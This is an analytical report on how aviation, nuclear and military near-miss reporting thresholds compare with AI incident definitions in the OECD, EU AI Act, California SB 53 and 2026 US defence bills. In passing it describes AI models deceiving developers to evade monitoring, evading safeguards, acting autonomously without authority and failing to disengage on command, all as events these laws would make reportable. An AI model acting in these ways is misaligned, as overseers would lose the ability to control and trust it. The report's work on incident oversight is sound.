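Designers give nuclear plants several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that one failure does not release radiation. A plant can therefore lose most of its protection while producing electricity as usual. How close it came to an accident can't be measured as a distance, as it can with two aircraft.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, rates events from 1 to 7, with 0 for events of no safety significance. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7. An event can receive a rating for harming people or the environment, releasing radiation inside a plant, or weakening defence in depth. A rating based on weakened defence in depth can apply even when nothing escaped and nobody was hurt, but it can't exceed level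 3.

For facilities other than operating power reactors, the scale's manual has raters count the independent safety layers that were left and then consider how bad the accident could have been if those had failed as well:

| Safety layers left | Worst possible accident at levels 5 to 7 | At level 3 or 4 | At level 1 or 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
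| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For operating power reactors, raters use a related procedure based on the availability of safety systems and how often a plant should expect the kind of disturbance that challenged them. They can also raise a rating by one level if the event exposed a common cause of failure, bad procedures or a poor safety culture.

In 1989, a turbine fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled several safety systems without releasing radiation. It was rated 3 on the International Nuclear Event Scale. A July 2006 event at Forsmark in Sweden was rated 2. An electrical disturbance cut the plant off from the grid, and two of its four emergency generators failed to supply power. The other two were enough to keep the reactor safe, but all four were of the same design, and the fault that disabled two could have disabled them all. Simply counting the working generators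 would therefore have overstated the remaining protection.

INES is a tool for telling the public how serious an event was, and countries take part voluntarily. Participating countries have agreed to inform the IAEA of events at level 2 or above within 24 hours. A plant operator's legal duty to report comes from national rules, and the American rules are more precise about alarms.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, requires reports when a safety system starts up. It distinguishes valid actuations from invalid ones. An actuation is valid if the system responded to real plant conditions that called for it, or if an operator started it on purpose. It is invalid if something else set it off, such as a drifting instrument or a worker who knocked a cabinet. Planned tests don't count. President Trump ordered a broad revision of the commission's regulations in May 2025. Before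 that, the deadlines were these:

| Event | Telephone call | Written report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency cooling water entered the reactor on a valid signal, or should have | 4 hours | 60 days |
| The protection system shut down a running reactor, on a valid signal or not | 4 hours | 60 days |
| Another listed safety system started on a valid signal | 8 hours | 60 days |
| Another listed safety system started on an invalid signal | No prompt call | 60 days, or a telephone call by then instead |
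| A condition could have prevented a safety system from doing its job | 8 hours | 60 days |

The words "or should have" in the first row cover missed detections. If the cooling system did not activate when it should have, the operator still has to call within four hours. The last row covers precursors.

The commission gives most false alarms low priority. If an invalid signal starts a standby pump, the plant has two months to report it and can do so by phone. That is reasonable in a power plant, where starting a pump or shutting down the reactor is nearly always the safe response, so a false actuation mostly costs money. In a weapon system, the response itself causes harm, so an invalid signal that started it would be the most urgent event to report. Warning systems can use the same distinction between valid and invalid signals, but they need different reporting deadlines.

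A barrier threshold also requires someone to identify the barriers beforehand, as nuclear engineers have to do before a plant opens. The operators at Forsmark knew that they had four generators and which of them were running. The watch team on Gettysburg did not know that its IFF was faulty, and would have counted the IFF as a barrier.

### Probability: how likely the accident was

Since 1979, the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has screened operating events at American reactors and estimated the probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong. An event or condition is a precursor if that probability, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

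A storm that hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020 illustrates the method. Winds brought down power lines and cut the plant off from the grid. The reactor shut down automatically, and the two emergency diesel generators started and ran for about a day until the grid connection returned. While they ran, storm debris began to clog a strainer in the water system that cools them, and the crew bypassed the strainer. Nobody was hurt, and the core was never short of cooling.

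The analysts treated the loss of the grid as certain, because it had happened. They adjusted the failure rates of equipment that the storm had affected, such as the strainers, and kept the usual rates for other components, even though those had worked that day. The method therefore differs from a count of outcomes, because it still assigns a chance of failure to a generator that ran successfully. The model then added up the probabilities of each combination of further failures that would have led to core damage.

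Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of losing both generators was one in 250, and that the crew would then have failed to cool the core by other means one time in five. The chance of both happening is one in 1,250, or 8 in 10,000. The real model's total, across many such combinations, was also about 8 in 10,000. This was among the highest values of the past two decades, and slightly below the cut-off for a significant precursor.

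When an event is this close to the threshold, its category is less informative than the number. A modest change in the assumed effect of debris on the generators could have moved Duane Arnold across the threshold, even though the storm and the crew's response would have been the same.

The programme also rates conditions in which no disturbance happened. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had been running normally, found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The analysts took more than two years to finish their assessment, which put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, well above the level that counts as significant.

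The operator's duty to report did not depend on either calculation. The analysts work largely from reports that operators have already filed under the rules on actuations and disabled safety systems. They use probability to rank those reports and to find, among hundreds of ordinary ones, the few that deserve a thorough study. An operator on shift couldn't calculate the probability, and the commission doesn't expect it.

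The estimates rest on decades of data about how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and on a detailed model of each plant, but their figures for human error are the least reliable inputs. Similar estimates for a missile-warning centre would depend much more on predicting human judgement, with far fewer data. The Senate counted four threat assessment conferences, which are far too few to estimate the chance of escalation precisely enough to place an event above or below any cut-off.

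### Named categories: from Dull Sword to Nucflash

The US military reports events involving its nuclear weapons by code words called flagwords. The Department of the Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024) lists what triggers each of them. In shortened form, from least to most severe:

| Flagword | Main triggers |
| --- | --- |
| Dull Sword | A safety deficiency short of an incident, such as a false sign that a weapon is launching or arming, or uncertified software on a system that needs nuclear certification |
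| Bent Spear | Damage that requires major rework, a sign that someone armed a weapon without authority, or an event that needs immediate action to keep a weapon safe |
| Empty Quiver | The loss, theft or seizure of a nuclear weapon |
| Broken Arrow | An accidental launch, detonation, fire, jettison or contamination that could not create a risk of war |
| Nucflash | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained detonation, launch or flight that could create a risk of war |

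A named category can contain a numerical limit. Faded Giant, a separate flagword for radiation, has a more serious form that applies to whole-body doses of 25 rem or more and a lesser form that starts at 5 rem.

Of these rules, Dull Sword comes closest to requiring reports of harmless misreadings. It covers any malfunction of the command and control system that produces indications, "suspected, false, or actual", that a critical function such as launch or arming has started. The malfunction is reportable even if nothing moves and nobody believes the display. The uncertified software is purely a precursor, because it is reportable even if it works perfectly. Units must also report a weapon's exposure to flood, earthquake or shock if there is any doubt about its condition.

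The exclusions reduce the number of reports. A brake fault that affects safe stopping on a weapons transporter is a Dull Sword, but a flat tyre is not. A momentary lapse in the rule that two people must always be present needs no report if nobody could have tampered with anything undetected. For intrusion alarms, units report major malfunctions and trends in failures under the manual, but leave out "false or nuisance alarms". The bear on the fence at Duluth would be a nuisance alarm. The wiring that made the alarm sound as a war klaxon at another base might count as a malfunction, though the definition is in a classified manual. Leaving out nuisance alarms is sensible except when one combines with a fault like that.

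Applying the list also takes more judgement than its code words suggest. An accidental missile launch is a Broken Arrow or a Nucflash depending on whether it could create a risk of war, and an aircraft that strays from its flight plan is a Nucflash if another state could perceive it as hostile. An officer therefore has to guess how another government, such as Russia's or China's, will interpret the event. The manual limits the damage from a wrong guess by requiring the agreement of the Air Force's weapons safety staff before anyone can downgrade a flagword.

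Urgent events are reported through a separate, faster channel. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026), in force since July, defines Nucflash as an event that could create the risk of a nuclear war and gives it the highest precedence of all operational reports. The first commander of an installation, wing or delta (the Space Force's equivalent of a wing) to learn of an event must report it without waiting for more information or to check whether another unit is already reporting. The watch cells that receive the messages may not delay them over grammar. Commands also run exercise reports, called White Pinnacle, to test the system's speed.

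According to Semper Admin Portal's *Operations Event Incident Reporting*, a guide to Marine Corps paperwork, the service must telephone the Pentagon's command center within 15 minutes of learning of an incident. *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, a private page that reproduces joint reporting rules from the 1990s, includes a sample message in which a nuclear-armed fighter goes down at sea and the voice report follows four minutes later. The written remarks include little beyond the rough position and the pilot's ejection, with more details to follow.

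Units can take longer to file a Dull Sword report. Sheppard Air Force Base in Texas gives its units three duty days to send one to the wing's safety office. The safety report is filed in addition to the operational one, so a serious event leads to a quick call to the people who may have to act and a slower investigation for those who have to prevent the next one. The Department of the Air Force uses safety investigations only to prevent mishaps and keeps them separate from discipline and lawsuits.

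A false attack warning fits badly into this scheme. The Nucflash triggers in the 2024 manual all concern what US and allied weapons do. The Dull Sword clause covers false signs of a launch or arming, which seems to mean the military's own weapons. A screen that falsely shows 2,020 Soviet missiles fits neither category under the manual's wording.

Other evidence suggests that a false missile warning could count as a Nucflash. In October 1979 Odom thought that a radar report of an incoming missile should have led to a NUCFLASH conference. Surf Wiki, an open reference site and a weak source for a military rule, lists threatening detections by a missile-warning system as a Nucflash trigger. The broad wording of the 2026 instruction could also cover a false warning that pushed forces towards war. The complete list of triggers is in a Joint Staff manual and an Air Force matrix on an internal site,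 and the 2026 revision removed the instruction's chapter on reporting for nuclear command and control. Outsiders can't tell from the public rules whether the alarm of 3 June 1980 would be a Nucflash today.

### What each kind of threshold costs

The five kinds differ most in what the person who has to report must know, and therefore in how soon they can do it:

| Threshold | What someone needs to know | How soon they can apply it | What it misses |
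| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Injuries and damage | At once for a death or a lost aircraft, weeks for a repair bill | Every error that did no damage |
| Margin | The gap, or what would have happened without evasive action | Minutes for a first guess, weeks for a firm answer | Events with no gap to measure, and encounters that nobody noticed |
| Barriers | Which safeguards failed, which were left, and whether they were independent | Hours, if someone has mapped them in advance | Safeguards that had failed without anyone knowing |
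| Probability | Failure rates and a model of the whole system | Months or years | Failures that the model leaves out |
| Named category | Whether the event matches the list | Minutes | Events that nobody thought to list |

The thresholds that an officer can apply within minutes depend on something visible, such as a wreck or a listed event, but they don't measure how close the event came to disaster. Estimating that takes specialists with records and time. If a regulator had made probability the trigger for a first report, the report on Davis-Besse would have arrived more than two years after workers found the hole.

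Nuclear power avoids this by using the thresholds in sequence. An operator calls within hours when a listed system has started or a safeguard was out of action. A written account follows within 60 days, and the probability estimate comes last. The first stage can include harmless events as long as it misses few dangerous ones. Britain's airprox system also starts with a pilot's opinion and assigns a risk category later.

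Regulators can also supplement mandatory reporting with voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA runs for pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers, in addition to what operators must report. Voluntary reports can include unusual events that a fixed list of reportable categories would miss. But a month without voluntary reports does not show that nothing happened, because people may have stopped submitting them.

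The thresholds also encourage different kinds of evasion. A unit can keep a repair estimate below $600,000, an airline can decide that an advisory was unnecessary, and a commander can describe an event so that it falls outside the list. Barrier rules are harder to evade when equipment records its own status, because an operator who wants to hide a failed generator has to alter the log as well as their own account. But these rules then depend on the log, which has no status to record when the safeguard is one officer's scepticism, as it was in Petrov's case.

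## Do existing and proposed AI incident definitions cover military near-misses?

Reporting rules in aviation, nuclear power and the armed forces mostly apply regardless of the technology involved, but governments have more recently begun to write rules specifically for AI. The main civil laws either require reports only after harm has happened, with few exceptions, or exclude the military. Two bills before the US Congress in 2026 would apply to the Department of Defense, and the House bill would cover many near-misses. Neither had become law by mid-November.

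### Civil definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions of AI incidents and hazards in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident.

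Under the OECD's definitions, an incident requires that harm has occurred, but a hazard does not. A false missile track that an analyst rejects is therefore a hazard. The OECD also counts a flaw that nobody has triggered yet as a hazard, so it uses the word more broadly than Wei and Heim, who separate flaws from near-misses.

A hazard does not require anything to have gone wrong. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports about AI and labels them as incidents or hazards, has labelled military AI projects as hazards merely because they exist. This follows from the definition, since developing a targeting system could plausibly lead to someone's death. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon's request for software that issues missile alerts within five seconds was a hazard before any contractor had written the software. The OECD's definitions impose no reporting requirements. The hazard label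 helps track where harm might come from, but it would not work as a reporting threshold because every unit with an AI targeting tool would have to report that it had one.

The European Union's AI Act does create a duty to report, but only for harm. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
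- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

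The third result matters for false alarms because it requires no physical injury. If police in Europe handcuffed a teenager at gunpoint after a false alert about a bag of crisps, as police did at Kenwood, lawyers could argue that the alert had led to a breach of his rights. If the police had learned in time that the alert had been cancelled and stayed away, the false alert would not have been reportable.

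Article 2(3) excludes AI systems in so far as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the use, so the Act could cover an image classifier at an airport but not the same classifier at an air base. The exclusion exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Even without it, the Act would not cover a military near-miss, because a near-miss leads to none of the four results.

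California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm: a theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does.)

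The fourth kind of incident does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a precursor rule, since the deception removes a barrier. It would not cover a radar classifier that mistakes debris for a warhead, because the classifier needs far less computing power to train than a frontier model and the error involves no deception. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

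### The House programme

A military programme first appeared in May 2026 as section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee's draft for the annual defence policy bill, H.R. 8800. The full committee sent the bill to the House floor in June. By then the programme had become section 1502, and the definition of a "covered AI incident" had grown from four clauses to six. In that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), an incident is an event in which an AI system meets at least one of these descriptions:

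| Clause | What the AI system does, in shortened form | In the May draft? | Must harm have occurred? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Causes unintended operational, safety or security harm | Yes | Yes |
| B | Operates outside authorised parameters or approved guardrails | Yes, but only for guardrails | No |
| C | Materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions | Yes | No injury, but a loss of performance |
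| D | Fails to respond when an operator orders it to disengage | No | No |
| E | Operates in a way that could have caused significant unintended harm | Yes, as clause D | No |
| F | Operates in a way that raises concerns about control and autonomy | No | No |

The programme would cover development, testing and procurement as well as operations. The coverage of testing alone would have made a difference in the case of Patriot, whose software mislabelled tracks in a series of tests before anyone was killed. The Secretary of Defense would also have to require reports of a "covered AI vulnerability", an exploitable weakness or systemic issue in an AI system "or related component" that could affect a mission or create a safety risk. This definition doesn't require an event, so a precursor could be reportable before any misreading occurs.

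Clause D works like the barrier thresholds in nuclear power. If a weapon fires unless a person intervenes, the command to disengage may be the last barrier, and its failure would be reportable even if the weapon was pointing at an empty sky. Clause B can also apply without anyone having to guess what might have happened. If a warning tool's approval requires two sensors and it issues an alert based on one, that is reportable whether or not the alert was correct. Clause F has no comparable test. It does not specify whose concerns count or how serious they must be.

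### What "could have resulted" covers

Most near-misses would have to qualify under clause E, which covers a system that operates in a way that "under reasonably foreseeable circumstances, could have resulted in" significant unintended harm.

The Pentagon's existing mishap instruction uses a different test, in which a near-miss is an event that would have caused harm "under slightly different circumstances". The difference matters most for errors in calm periods. A false missile track on a quiet day might lead to a shot only in a crisis, with a captain authorized to fire and a broken IFF set. Together, these conditions are more than "slightly different", but a planner could foresee them all, and USS Gettysburg faced them all in one night. Clause E could therefore cover a peacetime misreading that would be dangerous only on alert.

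The clause is less clear about how many other failures someone may assume. The analyst in the opening example rejected a false label when several barriers to a launch still remained. If the reporting officer assumes only that she had accepted the label, the later barriers would probably have stopped the error, and he need not report it. If he assumes that all of them could have failed too, every false alarm is reportable. For the invented classifier from the first section, with a cut-off of 2, the first reading produces no reports a year and the second produces about 230.

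The word "could" favours the second reading. With the three barriers from the earlier example, one false alarm has a one in a thousand chance of ending in an unwarranted action, a risk that an officer might reasonably dismiss. But 230 such alarms a year would produce an unwarranted action about once every four years. Clause E sets no minimum probability for an event to count, and "significant" has no definition. Aviation's rule on collision advisories is just as vague about "substantial risk", but it does require an alarm that the crew had to obey.

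### Who reports, how fast, and what follows

The bill would make the Secretary require "prompt reporting" to one designated official, but it sets no deadline in hours or days and does not specify who has to file the report. An analyst, her commander and the company that built the classifier could each assume that another had filed it. "Prompt" might mean minutes in a missile battery and weeks in a software laboratory. That flexibility is sensible if the Secretary later sets separate deadlines for each setting, but without them a unit that reports after a month can argue that it was prompt.

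The official would then categorise each report by whether it needs a response across the whole department, within one programme, or locally. For the first two categories, the official would coordinate measures such as retesting or limits on deployment. A department-wide case would also require a written plan to correct the problem, and a check that any mitigations it includes were in place "before continued operational use".

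These categories measure how widely a problem needs fixing, not how close it came to disaster. A misaligned direction indicator in one missile unit needs only a local repair, even if it was seconds from bringing down an airliner, as one in an Iranian unit probably was in 2020. A minor bug in software that every service uses might need a department-wide response even if it never endangered anyone. Anyone who used the categories as a severity scale would rank the bug above the misaligned indicator.

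The requirement to check fixes before continued use could also discourage the official from choosing the highest category. That check makes sense for a planning tool that a headquarters can do without for a week, but a missile-warning system is much harder to suspend. The words "if any" allow some flexibility, because a plan without mitigation measures would have nothing to check.

The bill would protect people who report in good faith, including service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors. The department could not punish them or take action against their contracts "on the basis of that report alone". This protection applies to reports made through a special disclosure process, which the text says people "may" use. It is unclear whether it also covers the compulsory reports. The ban on retaliation covers the department's conduct, so it may not help a subcontractor's engineer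 whose own employer dismisses her.

Congress would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031 with the number of reports, their categories and the main trends. The June version added a requirement to describe each AI incident that killed or injured a member of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force. If a system like Patriot again shot down an American and a British aircraft, the department would have to individually describe the incident that killed the American pilot, but not the one that killed the British crew or the downing of an airliner carrying only civilians. Near-misses would appear in the totals and perhaps in the trends, so the committees might see that reports had risen from 40 to 400 without learning how close any incident came to causing a weapon to fire.

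### A Senate bill about security and model behaviour

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026. Its reporting duty applies to contractors that supply the department with frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models that the Secretary designates as important to national security. Unlike California's definition, the bill's has no fixed threshold for computing power.

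Under the bill, a contractor would have 72 hours from discovery to report the theft of model weights, a foreign adversary's attempt to gain access, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with data and safeguards. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and greater skill at cyberattacks. The Secretary could make other incidents reportable, but the bill sets no deadline for reporting them. Congress would receive notice within seven days of the contractor's first report or of the department's own discovery of an incident.

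Few of the incidents that S. 4656 covers have to involve harm. A failed theft attempt counts, and so does a vulnerability that nobody has exploited. The bill therefore covers near-misses, but mostly those in which someone nearly stole or corrupted a model. A misreading could fall under a general phrase about other behaviour that poses "a significant risk" to national security or to the department's operations, personnel or systems.

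That phrase applies only if the contractor had not previously disclosed the behaviour. Suppose a company warns the department at delivery that its model sometimes mistakes falling rocket stages for warheads. Every such error in service would then be outside this part of the definition. The condition prevents companies from repeatedly reporting the same weakness, but it also means the contractor need not report how often the weakness appears or how far each error gets, which was the information missing about Patriot.

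If a model runs on a classified military network, the contractor may also never hear that the analyst rejected the model's label. Other parts of the bill are more relevant to her case. Before the department could deploy what the bill calls a high-consequence application, such as one that fuses intelligence for lethal targeting, officials would have to ensure that it kept adequate logs. The people accountable for the application would need procedures for referring "anomalous outputs" to someone else for review. Those procedures could preserve a record of a caught misreading, but the bill would not require the analyst to send that record outside her chain of command.

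A draft from the U.S. Senate (2026), published on Senator Mark Warner's website in July, similarly defines an AI security incident as an event that "materially increases" either the risk that unauthorised people can extract information about a system or their ability to manipulate it. No harm has to occur. The definition resembles the nuclear industry's use of increased accident probability to identify precursors, but it covers only security breaches. It would exclude a case where a classifier misidentifies a radar track, because the error doesn't make the system easier to attack.

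Alejandro Ortega made a broader proposal in *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* (2025), drawing on rules for civil nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Providers would have to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. They would then notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help change their safety and security procedures. The proposal is mainly about threats such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control of AI systems. A written case could still be useful for military misreadings, because people could compare an event with the case's specific claims. If the case claimed that operators would reject false tracks within 30 seconds, and an operator took four minutes, the claim would be in doubt even if nobody fired.

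### Three test cases

The definitions differ on whether they cover three kinds of harmless error: a false track that an analyst rejects, a misreading of correct software output that the crew notices before firing, and an error from conventional software that may not count as AI.

| Definition | False track, rejected | Correct output, misread | Error in conventional software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
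| OECD incident | No | No | No |
| OECD hazard | Yes | Probably | Only if the software counts as AI |
| EU serious incident | No | No | No |
| California critical safety incident | No | No | No |
| House bill, June version | Probably, under clause E | Doubtful | Only if it counts as AI or a "related component" |
| S. 4656 | Only for a frontier model, and only if the risk is significant and undisclosed | No | Probably not |

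Whether the House bill covers the rejected track also depends on what the error caused before it was caught. If the track had led an air base to start its bombers' engines, as false displays did in June 1980, the unit might not need clause E. It could report "operational harm" under clause A, since crews had been sent to their aircraft unnecessarily. But the bill doesn't define operational harm, and another commander might call the same response a precaution that worked.

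The second case resembles the Vincennes shooting, in which the crew misread a correct altitude. Suppose a crew today made the same mistake with a display that clearly counts as AI, and corrected it with ten seconds to spare. Every clause in the House definition describes something the AI system does, and here the system worked correctly. The crew's error was dangerous, but it is hard to describe as the system operating in a harmful manner.

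The House committee seems to have noticed part of this gap. Between May and June, the programme's stated purpose grew to include failures "arising from human-machine teaming". An official could use that purpose to read clause E broadly and count a confusing display as part of how the system operates. A crew's report might also qualify as a vulnerability if someone recognised the display as the cause. But after a single misreading, people are likely to blame the crew. The design problem may become visible only after several reports, which the definition does not clearly require. The OECD's wording avoids this difficulty because it covers the use of an AI system as well as its malfunction.

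Whether the third case is covered depends on how the law defines AI. Both bills use the definition in a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems able to make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Patriot's classification software arguably fits, since it labelled radar tracks and could recommend or start an engagement. But the same law also describes AI as using "model inference", and a lawyer could argue that hand-written rules do not. Guidance in the EU's AI Act supports a narrower reading, excluding software that only executes rules people have defined.

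NORAD's faulty circuit of June 1980 is easier to classify. It made no predictions or recommendations, so it would not count as AI. If the same fault today corrupted data sent to an AI tool, and the tool then reported an attack, the circuit might count as a "related component" of the tool and be reportable as a vulnerability. If the corrupted data went straight to a commander's screen instead, the same false warning would be outside the programme.

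An officer on shift may not know which of these happened, because fusion software can combine an AI label with conventional tracking data before she sees it. If she must establish that the error involved AI before the duty to report applies, she will need an engineer to help her answer that question promptly. Some events in the third case are therefore likely to go unreported, even where a lawyer would eventually decide that the definition covered them.

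### Is the House definition too broad?

Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises government contractors, called the May draft's definitions "incredibly broad" in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). It objected that they cover harms beyond cyber incidents without defining those harms. The firm expected new compliance burdens and thought companies might hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if they had to report every weakness. It also considered the draft's protection for people who file reports weak, since a promise not to punish someone for a report "alone" would still allow punishment for what the report reveals.

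This is the view of a law firm whose clients would bear some of the costs, but its complaint about definitions is fair. It applies even more to the June version, which added the clause on "concerns". A contractor testing an early model may see hundreds of wrong labels a day, which the test is designed to find. Read literally, clause E would cover many of them, because they could have caused significant harm if the model had been in service. Companies could respond by testing less realistically or by showing the department only finished products. Either response would hide errors that the programme exists to find.

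A broad definition also creates more work for the official, who must categorise every report. If 20 warning systems each produced 230 false alarms a year and their units reported all of them, the official would receive 4,600 reports, or about 18 each working day. One of these might be as important as the six-second false display of May 1980 but look like the rest when it arrived.

The objection about contracts is weaker. The department must be able to stop buying a classifier that mistakes friendly jets for missiles, even if it learned of the problem from the manufacturer. A promise never to act on the content of a report would protect the company and leave pilots at risk. The bill's narrower promise at least separates the act of reporting from the fault it reveals, though a company may not trust officials to keep them separate.

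The best argument for a broad definition is that nobody can list in advance every way AI will mislead people. For example, none of the Air Force's nuclear flagwords clearly covers a false sign of an enemy attack, even though NORAD had seen several such false signs decades earlier. A general clause can cover failures its drafters did not imagine. The House bill also works much like Britain's airprox system, since people report first, an official sorts the reports afterwards, and the bill offers some protection against blame.

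Another section of the same defence bill, in the House Armed Services Committee draft, aims to speed up deployment by letting the department use AI models on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Testers can find common errors in a month but are unlikely to find rare ones, so more of the evidence of rare errors would have to come from use. A narrow incident definition based on known failures would miss much of that evidence.

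These arguments better support a low threshold for recording events than a low threshold for reporting them. Software can save thousands of rejected labels with little effort, whereas each report takes time from an operator and an official. The House bill requires a way to obtain logs and system data for analysis, but it does not separate events that a machine should record from those that a person must report. If the Secretary's regulations made that distinction, Wiley's objection would be much weaker, even with the definition unchanged. If they didn't, clause E would probably cover less in practice, because busy units would decide for themselves which false alarms to report.

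### What has become of the bills

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. The official record of that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists section 2224b of title 10 among the laws it refers to. The programme would receive that section number, so it probably survived the vote. The record lists only references, so it does not show whether the six clauses changed.

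The Senate has its own defence bill, S. 4784, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Negotiators from the two chambers must agree on a single text, so the House's wording could change or disappear even if both sides want a reporting programme. Their main disputes, which have little to do with AI, are about total defence spending and possible renewed military action against Iran. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because of these disagreements. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expects the policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

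Another House bill, H.R. 10189, also appears from its title to set reporting rules. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the Armed Services Committee the same day, with no later action (FastDemocracy, *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act*, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and members would have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, have promised close oversight of the Pentagon but could write a different definition.

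## Which tests could decide whether an AI misreading is reportable?

Neither bill before Congress gives an officer a test for deciding whether to report a false missile track she has just rejected. Researchers on AI incidents have not agreed on one either. Wei and Heim write that a regulator can invite reports of any possible problem, publish a list of incident types, or set a threshold based on outcomes, system behaviour or broken procedures. They consider it unclear which of these suits AI. As of April 2026, Gomez, Harré and colleagues knew of no binding AI framework that required near-miss reporting (*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026).

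Some legislators have moved away from counting casualties. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final act adopts California's definition, which includes one kind of incident without harm.

Five tests could fill the gap for misreadings. They adapt rules from aviation, nuclear power and the armed forces, but none has any official standing, and the numbers in them are only examples. An event is reportable under:

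- the barrier test, if the misreading passed at least one barrier
- the response test, if forces, police or the public did something because of the misreading before anyone corrected it
- the time test, if less than a quarter of the time for a decision remained when someone caught the misreading
- the probability test, if the misreading had more than a one in 100 chance of causing an unwarranted action, counting from the last barrier it passed
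- the limits test, if the system did something that its approval does not allow

### The case for and against each test

An officer can apply the barrier test with a written procedure and a log, without guessing what might have happened. The result does not depend on whether anyone was hurt. The test's main failure is that it treats all barriers as equal. A supervisor who glances at an analyst's conclusion counts the same as the analyst who studied the raw radar data. The test also ignores how many barriers remain. A misreading that has passed one of six barriers is still far from causing a launch, but one that has passed the only barrier has already caused a shot. Counting the remaining barriers would be better if officers could be sure that those barriers worked, but the crew of USS Gettysburg could not be sure of this.

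The best argument for the response test is that outsiders can check the result, because engine starts, police dispatches and phone alerts all leave records. Nobody has to establish first whether AI caused the error, which can take days. By contrast, AI involvement is the first criterion in Gomez and colleagues' framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. When they applied it to an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, they discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The response test misses dangerous errors that one person quietly stops, because they trigger no wider response. It could also discourage sensible precautions, since a commander who knows that readying his crews will trigger an inquiry may decide not to ready them.

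The time test needs only timestamps, and US forces may already measure something similar. The Nautilus Institute, a security think tank, obtained a redacted copy of US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, which the command may since have replaced. The copy's ten performance measures are blacked out, but Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, infers that they include the time between a warning and the predicted impact.

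However, one person may catch a misreading early that others would have missed. The deadline is also partly fictional when the missile doesn't exist. If the false track shifts on the screen, its predicted moment of impact shifts too, so the same decision can count as late instead of early.

Only the probability test tries to measure danger directly, so a lucky outcome doesn't lower its result. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, workers kept the reactor core safe with improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* notes that no rule had required the warehouse to stock the spare parts they used. The NRC later estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

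Warning centres lack comparable data, and a precise number based on guesses could be worse than none. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), Hayes argues that Strategic Command's methods for estimating the reliability of its command procedures may give commanders false confidence.

The probability test also needs a fixed starting point. If the calculation includes the fact that an analyst caught the error, the chance of unwarranted action is zero for every misreading that someone stopped. The calculation must therefore start just before the analyst saw the misreading and include the chance that they would have accepted it. The rule must also specify which action it covers. In June 1980 the chance of a force movement was 100%, because bomber crews ran to their aircraft, but the chance of a nuclear launch was far lower.

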